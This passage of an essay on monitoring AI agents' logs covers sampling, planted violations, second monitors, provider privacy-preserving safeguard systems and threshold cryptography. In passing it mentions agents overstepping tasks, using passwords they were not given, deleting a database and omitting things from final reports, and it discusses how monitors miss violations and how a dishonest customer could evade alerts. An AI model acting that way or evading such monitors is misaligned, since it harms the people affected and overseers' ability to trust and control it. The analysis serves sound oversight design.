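Deterrence is another argument for reading some logs without suspicion. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied an authority that can check what people report about their income or losses only by paying for an audit. They showed that it should audit at random instead of always auditing some reports and never others. If cheating gains someone $1,000 and the fine is $20,000, cheating loses money on average whenever the chance of an audit is above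 5%, so auditing everyone would waste money. But if people know which reports the authority never checks, they can cheat on those without risking a fine.

If people read only flagged logs, an engineer who knows what the monitor ignores can be certain that no one will read a particular log. A small chance of a random reading would remove that certainty, but it would deter the engineer only if it were large enough to worry about. With 50 random readings among 50 to 100 million logs, each log would have a one in a million chance of being read, or less. At those odds, the penalty would have to be at least $1 billion to deter someone who stood to gain $1,000.

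Deterrence is even less certain when the suspect is the agent. An agent has no account or money to lose, and nobody knows whether a small chance of later punishment would change what it does. The deterrence argument is strongest for employees and customers who use agents repeatedly and have something to lose.

American law allows some inspections without suspicion of a particular person. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a tenant in San Francisco refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to insist on a warrant, but that the inspectors didn't need evidence of a problem in his home to get one. They could rely on reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection.

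The Court gave three main reasons. The public had long accepted such inspections, and no other method seemed likely to find hazards such as faulty wiring, which can't be seen from the street. The inspections were also a fairly limited invasion of privacy, because they were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime.

The second reason is the strongest one for logs, because a missed violation, like faulty wiring, can be invisible from outside until it does damage. The counterpart to the warrant could be a plan, approved by someone outside the review team, that a program follows to choose the logs. Reviewers then couldn't call a reading "random" in order to look at a particular customer.

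### The case against reading customers' logs at random

The Court's other reasons apply poorly to customers' logs. The public has no long history of accepting that strangers may read its files without suspicion of wrongdoing. An inspector checking the wiring learns little about a tenant's private life, but a reviewer who opened the online shop's log would see the shopper's address and the email about the colleague's operation. The inspector also knows where to look for faulty wiring, while a reviewer searching for an unknown kind of violation would have to read nearly everything.

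The purpose of reading logs without suspicion may not be harmless either. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks where police stopped cars without suspicion to look for drugs, because their main purpose was to detect ordinary crime. It did so even though about 9% of the stops led to an arrest for some offence, a far higher rate than we could expect from random log reading. The decision doesn't bind providers, but its distinction between purposes is useful. Reading logs to measure the monitor is easier to defend than reading them to catch the customer, but customers have little reason to believe that the provider is only measuring the monitor if it can close their accounts over what it finds.

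The project would also affect many people. In the example, reading every flagged log would expose about 1,000 innocent logs. Reading 30,000 unflagged logs would expose about 30 times as many, because virtually all of them would be innocent. At the earlier illustrative figures of $50 per log for a reviewer's time and $500 per log for the loss of privacy, the project would cost $1.5 million in staff time and cause a loss of privacy valued at $15 million.

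Those drawbacks might be acceptable if nothing else could find a dangerous gap in the monitor. A provider could reduce them by giving a credit to customers whose logs it had read at random, much as the best scheme in Mookherjee and Png's model rewards people whose honesty an audit confirms. But the credit would go to the shop, not to the shopper or the colleague.

Most of these objections do not apply to internal tests, whose logs may contain no private information about anyone. A company that runs millions of test sessions has little excuse for never reading a random sample of the logs. Reading random logs of employees' ordinary work is harder to justify, although the employer can warn them in advance and exclude mailboxes and personnel files.

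### Other ways to estimate what the monitor misses

Several methods could provide some of the same information without opening customers' logs at random.

| Method | Whose privacy it affects | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random internal logs | Employees, or nobody in pure tests | Unexpected behaviour by the provider's own agents | Crimes and attacks by customers |
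| A sample of discarded flags | People in logs that software has already flagged | Mistakes by the filter | Violations that were never flagged |
| Volunteers' logs | Volunteers, and third parties in their files | Agents' mistakes in real work | Deliberate misuse |
| Planted violations | Nobody, if the data is invented | Failures to catch known kinds of violation | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
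| Employees' reports | People in the logs reported | Problems that users notice | Subtle or hidden conduct |
| A second monitor | Nobody, until a person reads its flags | Violations that only one monitor misses | Violations that both monitors miss |

*Discarded flags* are the obvious place to start. Anthropic's software discards about 99,950 flags a week before anyone reads the logs. If reviewers read 300 of those logs at random and found no real violation, they could say with 95% confidence that the software was discarding at most about 1,000 real violations a week. That limit is still loose, but establishing it would take only 50 hours, and every log in the sample would already have a flag.

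A provider can learn only a limited amount about its customers from a random sample of internal logs. Internal agents mostly write code and run experiments, and their users are employees who could lose their jobs for misusing them. A monitor could be very good at spotting an agent that tampers with a training run and still miss a customer who uses an agent to defraud pensioners.

*Volunteers* would bring the sample closer to real use. The shop might let the provider read a few of its logs in return for a discount, especially if it could remove some first. People who planned to misuse an agent wouldn't volunteer, so the results would underestimate deliberate misuse. They should be more reliable for the agent's own mistakes, such as overeager actions, since the agent has no information about whether its user volunteered. The shop still couldn't consent for the shopper or the colleague, so the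 provider should replace names and contact details before anyone reads the logs.

### Planted violations

Planting violations is a much more efficient way to measure a monitor's miss rate than looking for rare real ones, because the testers know where the planted violations are and nobody has to read 30,000 logs that contain none. If a company plants 200 violations in its logs and the monitor misses 20, the best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, and the true rate for violations of that kind is probably between 7% and 15%.

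Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents from American regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays to see how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. The regulator knows the correct results for the test samples, but the laboratories don't. In both cases, the test happens during ordinary work, so it measures the staff as well as the equipment.

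Tests of AI monitors have so far focused on the software. Apollo Research has inserted failures of varying severity into real agent logs to test Anthropic's auto mode and a similar system at OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' flags.

A review process can miss many more violations than any single stage of it does. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of violations, the filter keeps 80% of those, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the ones they see. Together they catch only 65%. A company that tested only the monitor would report a miss rate of 10% when the real figure was 35%. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

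Planted tests can also reveal a monitor that isn't running. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026 used them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. A later software search found no evidence of worrying misuse. A harmless test request that should have been blocked would have exposed the problem on the first day.

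Planted tests cover only the violations that testers think of. If testers plant 200 unauthorised logins, they learn how well the monitor detects unauthorised logins, but not other violations. They can broaden the test by copying real incidents from other companies and hiring outsiders to invent new ones. People and AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so a planted violation should look like ordinary work and appear at an unpredictable time.

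### Reports and second monitors

OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees reported, but the rule of three applies here too. If employees had reported 30 incidents, the monitor could still miss up to about 10% of incidents of that kind. If they had reported only five, it could miss up to about 45%.

Incidents discovered through the damage they cause are also useful. After an agent deletes a database or someone harmed by a customer complains, the provider can check whether the monitor had flagged the log. This requires reading a log only when something has already gone wrong. The provider has to check customers' logs before deleting them, which Anthropic usually does after 30 days.

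A provider can use a second monitor to estimate misses on a much larger scale. Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A provider could run the stronger classifier on a random sample of logs to learn what its regular monitor misses. People would read only the logs on which the two disagreed and that met the usual standard of evidence.

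If the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, the overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many violations both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one monitor finds 90 real violations, the other finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second monitor has found 80% of the first one's violations, so its 80 are probably about 80% of the total, which makes the total about 100. Together the monitors have found 98, so both probably missed about two.

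The estimate is too low when both monitors miss the same kinds of violation. If there were another 50 violations that neither monitor could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100. Planted violations can reveal some of the kinds that both monitors miss, and people reading randomly chosen logs can find others, at least in internal logs. Using models from different companies as monitors might also help, although sending one company's logs to another would create a new privacy problem.

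A provider should use all of these methods before it reads customers' logs at random. If the results suggested a serious gap that nothing else could explain, a small random sample might be justified, under conditions similar to those in *Camara*. The provider would announce the inspection in advance, let a program choose the logs, and have someone outside the review team approve the sample size. Reviewers would see redacted excerpts first. The provider would promise not to penalise customers for what it found, except where someone was in danger or the law required a report.

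## Can misuse be caught without the provider's staff reading anything?

A provider's staff see someone else's files whether they read flagged logs or random ones. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system meant to catch misuse without any of their staff reading a customer's logs. Both systems could probably expose an intruder or a runaway agent at an honest company, but they would work much less well against a dishonest company. The customer's staff would also have to do much of the reading instead.

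Both systems look for patterns across many requests. Axios quoted an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack. Under ordinary zero data retention, the first conversation is gone before the second begins. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Somebody therefore has to store the logs, and both companies propose that the customer control the stored copy.

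### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. At the online shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's requests and the model's replies go into storage that the shop controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own systems, encrypted with a key that the shop controls.
2. Automated systems read related requests together and look for signs of misuse.
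3. If they find any, OpenAI's staff receive the category of activity and its severity. The shop receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the log, even after a flag.
5. The shop investigates using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI part of the log.

For the login at step 31, OpenAI might receive only "unauthorised access, high severity", and would learn nothing about the shopper or the colleague.

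The early testers include Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September. Neither seems to have become public by early December, although OpenAI could have started the rollout with selected customers without announcing it. Without the paper, outsiders have only a short description of Private Safety Processing.

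### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system is further along. The company announced it on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Customers keep prompts and replies for 30 days on servers they control, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen customer credentials.

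When the software detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage. The case contains no prompts or replies, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the conversations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

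| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the log is | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's | The customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the key | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Related requests and replies | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider's staff receive | A category and a severity | The customer's report |
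| Who reviews the log | The customer | The customer's security team |
| Latest known stage | Tests with early customers | Public beta |

A customer has to choose these protections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company could presumably use its own storage and still let Anthropic's staff review flags.

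The arrangement also depends on where the customer gets the model. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and Microsoft Foundry doesn't have them yet. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, zero data retention for eligible customers using Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. It plans to let customers in Anthropic's program hold the data in their own storage.

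Both systems keep the exception for suspected child sexual abuse images. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. AWS may store and review a flagged input or output, but only to determine whether it is abuse material. The exception should be narrow, since a reviewer who needs to see one image has no reason to read the rest of the log. Even then, a stranger could see an innocent family photograph, as happened to the father in San Francisco.

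### What the customer's key protects

Encryption scrambles the stored log so that software needs a key to read it. If the shop controls the key, it can record each use and withdraw the key at any time. An employee at the provider can't browse the log, and a thief who copies the disks can't read it.

The monitor can still read the log despite the key, and whoever runs the monitor's computer could in principle copy the text while it is decrypted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies in the summer for not explaining how their software would read data that their staff couldn't see. Anthropic warns customers that they may have to pay "egress" fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. This suggests that at least some logs leave the customer's storage for analysis. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the logs stay within the cloud company's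 environment.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes two technical ways to close this gap that work well together. With confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so the machine's operator can't look inside. With remote attestation, the processor signs a statement that identifies the software it has loaded. The shop's key service could then release the key only to an approved version of the monitor. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in these processors, but attacking one is much harder than opening a file.

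Attestation identifies the program but can't show that it works well or that its output is harmless. OpenAI's narrow signal helps with the second problem by limiting what the output can reveal. If there were 20 categories and five severity levels, each flag could carry only one of 100 possible messages, which isn't enough to spell out a name. An auditor could check that limit without understanding the whole monitor. A free-text summary would be far harder to check, because news of the colleague's operation could appear anywhere in it.

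Tetali lists updates as another open problem. A provider has to change its monitor whenever attackers find a new method, and somebody then has to approve both the new code and the monitor's written instructions. One added line, such as "also flag discussions of our competitors", would turn a safety monitor into a tool for commercial spying. Publishing the instructions would help attackers, so an outside auditor would probably have to read them in confidence. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, and these are candidates for the work.

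Customers also need to know whether the monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors for almost a year. The company could still search the stored transcripts afterwards, but if customers hold the logs and delete them after 30 days, most of the evidence from a gap that long would be gone. The shop could protect itself by planting a fake violation every week and checking that an alert arrives.

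### When the customer is the suspect

The shop wants to know if the engineer is stealing orders, an intruder has the engineer's password, or the agent has gone beyond its task. Its security manager can also find out things the provider can't, such as whether somebody approved the login by phone. This design suits cases of stolen credentials particularly well, because each request made with them can look normal and the real owner is most likely to notice that something is wrong.

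If the shop is a front for fraud, Anthropic's design sends the alert to the fraudsters. They can ignore it, report a false alarm, or study it to learn what set off the monitor. They might also spread their activity over a longer period than the software examines. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long that period was.

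Anthropic reduces this risk by restricting the system to eligible customers. It developed the design with more than 100 of them, and its discussions included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies have auditors and regulators, and they have a lot to lose. A front company would presumably struggle to qualify. Under the temporary zero-retention arrangement, real-time classifiers still checked all traffic, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

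OpenAI's design works somewhat better against a dishonest customer because OpenAI receives a signal of its own. If the signals continued while the shop kept reporting that nothing was wrong, OpenAI would have reason to doubt the shop, but its staff still couldn't read anything to check. AWS uses a blunter method. It asks the customer about its use and suspends access if the customer doesn't reply, so a competent fraudster would reply to avoid suspension.

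A provider could also take its suspicions to the police, who could seek a warrant for the logs on the shop's own servers. But the provider would have little evidence to give them, because "Fraud, high severity" is the kind of bare conclusion that the Supreme Court held insufficient in *Gates*. An independent investigator might be more useful. The customer's contract could name an outside firm that both sides trust, and let it read specified steps if the provider received repeated serious signals about the customer itself.

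### Can a provider ban someone on evidence it hasn't seen?

A provider that bans an account based on a flag's category and severity relies entirely on its monitor. If only 8% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, and every flag leads to a ban, 92% of bans would be mistaken. Even at 90% precision, one ban in ten would be wrong. A flag could justify a short suspension, but a permanent ban should require high measured precision for that category of flag and a chance for the customer to respond first.

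When nobody at the provider reads the logs, it is hard to measure what share of its flags are correct. The provider learns whether a flag was correct only if the customer shares the result, and customers who misused the model have good reason not to. Innocent customers may stay silent too. A law firm, for example, may be unable to disclose the confidential documents that would clear it. OpenAI's promise that customers can share evidence to appeal is therefore less useful to the customers who most need privacy.

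The monitor's signal would be more useful if it named the rule and the step number, which would reveal almost nothing about the shopper. The provider could also send the shop a small program that returns only a yes or a no. It might check whether the password used at step 31 was on the list approved for the task. The shop could inspect the program before running it, but a dishonest shop could still falsify the list.

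### Who does the reading, and who pays?

Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers who store the data pay their cloud company for the storage and for each time software reads it. They also have to pay people to review the alerts, which is probably the larger expense. A monitor like the one in the earlier example would raise about 1,090 alerts per million logs. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 180 hours, or more than a month of work.

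A large bank already employs people to investigate alerts, and Anthropic says that many regulated customers insisted on using their own staff. Unlike an AI company's staff, these people are cleared to see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information. But a small company may have no security team, and the only person able to understand an alert may be the engineer it concerns.

This arrangement also weakens the provider's incentive to avoid false alarms, because customers read the flags and the provider doesn't pay staff to review mistaken ones. It can therefore make the monitor more sensitive at little cost to itself. Customers could push back by comparing their false-alarm rates and complaining if they were high.

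The change might make things worse for the colleague whose email was in the log, because a reviewer at the shop might sit at the next desk, while a reviewer at Anthropic would be a stranger who would probably forget her name. The shop therefore needs its own rule about when its security team may open a log and how much they may read, since neither system supplies one.

### A threshold built into the mathematics

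A company can change its policy on reading logs, and staff can ignore it, as the NSA's analysts did. In August 2021, Apple proposed a system to find known child sexual abuse images among photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage. Reviewers would have been technically unable to open anything until an account had about 30 matches.

The phone would compute a hash of each photograph and compare it, in encrypted form, with a list of hashes of known images. Unlike the exact hashes in the appeals cases, Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, gave the same result for a resized or slightly altered copy. The phone would attach to each photograph an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy. Apple could open only the vouchers for matching photographs, and only once the number of matches passed the threshold. A person would then check the copies before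 Apple closed the account and reported it.

The threshold relied on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a key into pieces so that a certain number of them reveal the key and any smaller number reveal nothing. Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that opening the vouchers should take two matches. The software chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7:

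y = 7 + 3x

Each match releases one point on the line, such as (1, 10) or (2, 13). Someone with only the first point can draw a line from it to any point on the axis, so they can't tell whether the key is 7 or 700. Only one line passes through both points. It rises by 3 at each step, so it crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key.

The software would require three matches by using a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For 30 matches, it would use a curve with 30 unknown coefficients. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that too few points don't narrow down the possibilities. Apple's phones would also have added fake matches to stop the company from counting the real ones below the threshold.

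No manager could have approved an exception at 29 matches. But this limit protected only the scan results. Apple held keys to most iCloud photographs at the time, so it could still open the photographs themselves if police brought a warrant.

### Why 30 matches, and when the calculation fails

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) reported three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photographs. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 30 times higher, and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

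If errors are independent and an account would have m false matches on average, the chance of at least k is approximately:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For a collection of 5 million innocent photographs, the expected number of false matches, m, is 5. The chance of at least one false match is more than 99%, but the chance of 30 or more is about one in 35 trillion.

A threshold would protect users of agents in the same way. The engineer in the earlier example has 2,000 logs a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and so can expect two false flags a year.

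| Flags needed before a reviewer can open anything | Chance that this innocent engineer reaches the threshold in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 21,500 |

These figures are right only if the monitor's errors are independent of each other. Suppose a database administrator does unusual but legitimate work, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of their logs. With 2,000 logs a year, the administrator would get about 100 false flags and pass a threshold of 10 within weeks. Raising the threshold to 30 would only delay this. If one engineer in 100 did similar work, about 1% of innocent engineers would reach 10 flags, more than 200 times the rate in the table.

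Photographs can produce related errors too. If one picture in a burst of 30 resembled an image on the list, the other 29 might match, unless the software counted them as one. People can also cause errors on purpose. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from its software and created different pictures with the same hash. Somebody could have used the technique to send a victim 30 harmless pictures that would all match. Apple's answer was to run a second, secret hash on its servers before anyone looked at the pictures.

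A high threshold can also miss serious misuse. Someone with 29 known abuse images would have stayed below Apple's threshold, and an agent that steals a database needs to do it only once.

### The critics, and Apple's withdrawal

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known case against scanning of this kind. The fourteen computer scientists objected to putting a scanner on everyone's device, where it would search people nobody suspected of anything. Their main concern was the list of targets, because users couldn't tell what a list of hashes contained and a government could demand that political images be added. Criminals could also study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it.

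Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. The critics saw this as a policy promise that a new law could override. Secret sharing controls how many matches are needed but doesn't affect what counts as a match.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, to the dismay of some child-protection groups. In a 2023 letter to one of them, Apple largely adopted the critics' reasoning, warning that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

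The objection to scanning people's own devices applies less to AI agents, because the customer has already sent the text to the provider's model. The objection that the search targets could change is stronger, because a provider could redirect a language model by rewriting a sentence in its instructions, while Apple would have needed hashes of particular images to search for something new.

### Could it work for a language model's judgment?

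Apple's cryptography opened a voucher only if the photograph's hash matched one on the list, so the photograph supplied part of what was needed to unlock the voucher. Two unauthorised logins can look completely different, so no hash would identify both. A language model therefore has to read and judge each log, and the cryptography can't verify its judgment.

Secret sharing could still control what happens after that judgment. Each flag would release one piece of the key that decrypts the flagged excerpts, and three flags within 30 days might be enough to decrypt them. The monitor would have to run on attested hardware, because a provider that could run its own software instead could release the pieces at any time. A more serious violation, such as an agent stealing a database in a single step, could release all three pieces at once, but the protection would then again rest on one judgment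 by one model.

Related errors would be a bigger problem than they were for Apple. If the model misunderstands a customer's business, it will probably misunderstand it every day. An attacker could also put text that resembles a violation into several files and wait for the agent to open them. The pieces of evidence should therefore be of different kinds, such as the model's flag and a simple program's check that nobody had approved the password.

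People can also hold pieces of a key, which may be the most practical use of the method. The provider could split a log's key among the monitor, the reviewer and an approver from another team, and require all three pieces to open the log. The reviewer then couldn't skip the approval. The approver might still approve every request without reading it, which cryptography can't prevent.

### Patterns without individuals

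Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024) goes furthest in hiding individual conversations from staff. Claude reads a large sample of conversations and notes features of each, such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and summary that leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for anything identifying. An analyst sees only the groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

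In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio has also found a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam intended to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that checked each one separately would have missed the network. It also showed errors in existing classifiers, such as flagging people who wanted help with their own CVs.

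A tool like this could show from agent logs that many customers' agents had started using passwords they weren't given, or that a new model often left things out of its final reports. A provider could then improve the monitor without opening anyone's log. But Clio works on conversations that Anthropic holds, and the company excluded customers with zero data retention. To cover logs in customers' own storage, the software would have to run there and send back only the groups.

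Clio's privacy protections also prevent it from settling individual cases. A violation that happens once is too rare to form a group, so the shop's log would probably end up under a heading like "repairing failed data imports", alongside thousands of ordinary repairs. A suspicious group doesn't prove much about its members either, since somebody researching spam might write the same prompts as a spammer. For safety investigations, authorised staff at Anthropic can trace a group back to the accounts in it, but they then need separate evidence about each account. A summary of a thousand repairs can't establish whether the shop's agent had permission to use the password, so somebody has to look at step 31 or ask the shop.
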